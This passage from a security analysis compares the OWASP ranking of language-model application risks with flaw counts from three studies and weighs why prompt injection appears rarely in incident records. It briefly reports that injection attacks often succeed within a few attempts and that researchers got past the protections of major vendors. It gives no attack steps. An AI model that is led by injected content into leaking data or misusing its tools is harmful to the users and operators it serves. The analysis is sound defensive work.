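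Excessive agency, which means giving a model more functions, permissions or independence than it needs, rose from sixth to third. Michael Bargury of Zenity, a company that supports the OWASP project, considers it the risk for which expert opinion most clearly matches recorded incidents. The shop's order lookup belongs in this category.

A ranking of risks across all services doesn't measure how severe a gap is in one of them, so the fall of improper output handling from fifth to tenth is no reason for the shop to postpone its sanitiser. At the shop, a script that used an employee's login to read and change orders would score 9.3 in CVSS.

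### Three studies of published flaws

Three studies already mentioned counted flaws in open-source software for language models. They differ widely on how many depend on the model's behaviour.

| Study | Flaws examined | Flaws that depend on the model's behaviour | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifat and colleagues | 100 | 18 that involve prompt injection | 18% |
| Wang and colleagues | 529 | 24 that involve unchecked model output | 4.5% |
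| Ma and colleagues | 2,888 | 41 that an attacker can't exploit without the model | 1.4% |

The shares differ mainly because the researchers counted different things. Shifat and colleagues began with 295 advisories that mention language models, then drew their 100 from software built around such models or often used with them. They allowed several labels for each advisory, which partly explains their high figure for supply-chain risks, since other developers build on the affected packages.

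Ma and colleagues started with all the published flaws in 230 software components and accepted only 116 as relevant. Of these, 41 are in the table and 75 are ordinary flaws in software for language models. In another collection they cite, only 11 of 1,229 flaws required the model.

Wang and colleagues classified 431 of the 529 flaws they studied, or 81.5%, as traditional. Path traversal accounted for 121 of them and faulty access control for 76. Of the 24 flaws that involved unchecked output, 11 let an attacker inject code or commands, five led to SQL injection, four to file manipulation, three to cross-site scripting and one to server-side request forgery.

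All three studies support spending most of a review on conventional weaknesses. But they count flaws rather than attacks, and they cover shared software, whose developers publish advisories. A shop that finds a missing ownership check in its own order lookup will probably fix it without telling anyone, so such gaps are probably more common than the counts suggest.

The severity labels in the advisories don't help much in choosing what to repair first, because about 65% of the advisories that Shifat and colleagues collected are rated high or critical. An operator still has to find out which flaws an outsider can reach and what privileges the affected program has.

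### Why injection causes so few recorded incidents

OWASP attributes the difference between the vote and the record to what it calls the defence effect. Teams work so hard against injection that "fewer clean exploits reach a public database", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine. If this is right, a low count of recorded exploits partly reflects successful defence.

Some of the evidence doesn't fit this explanation. Teams also work hard to prevent leaks of sensitive data, yet OWASP found that the vote and the incidents agree closely for that risk. Defences against injection are also too weak to explain a near absence of incidents. At least a fifth of attacks on several current models succeeded within 15 attempts, and researchers got past the protections of Microsoft, Google and Atlassian, which have larger security teams than most companies.

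Under-reporting may explain more. As with the attack on Rovo, victims often have nothing to report. An injection can also be recorded under another name, because a company that discovers leaked data may never learn what caused the leak. The categories also overlap. Of the 18 advisories that involve injection, ten also involve excessive agency, ten involve improper output handling and five involve disclosure of sensitive information. If whoever classifies an incident records only its most visible consequence, injection will be missing from many of the counts.

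Experts may also overrate injection because they often hear about the published cases. Most of these are demonstrations by security firms, some of which sell protection against injection. Criminals may have easier methods. Nearly half of the public services that Wang and colleagues examined had a known flaw that an attacker could exploit remotely, so there was little need to manipulate the model.

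Under-reporting seems the best of the three explanations, but the evidence for it is indirect, and all three may be partly true. OWASP could test for under-reporting by re-examining a sample of disclosure incidents for signs of injection. Operators could test the defence effect by publishing how many serious attempts they block for each one that succeeds. If neither test found much evidence, overrating would become the more likely explanation.

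The shop's worst gap deserves its high rating whatever such tests find, because a visitor may not even need an injection to exploit it.
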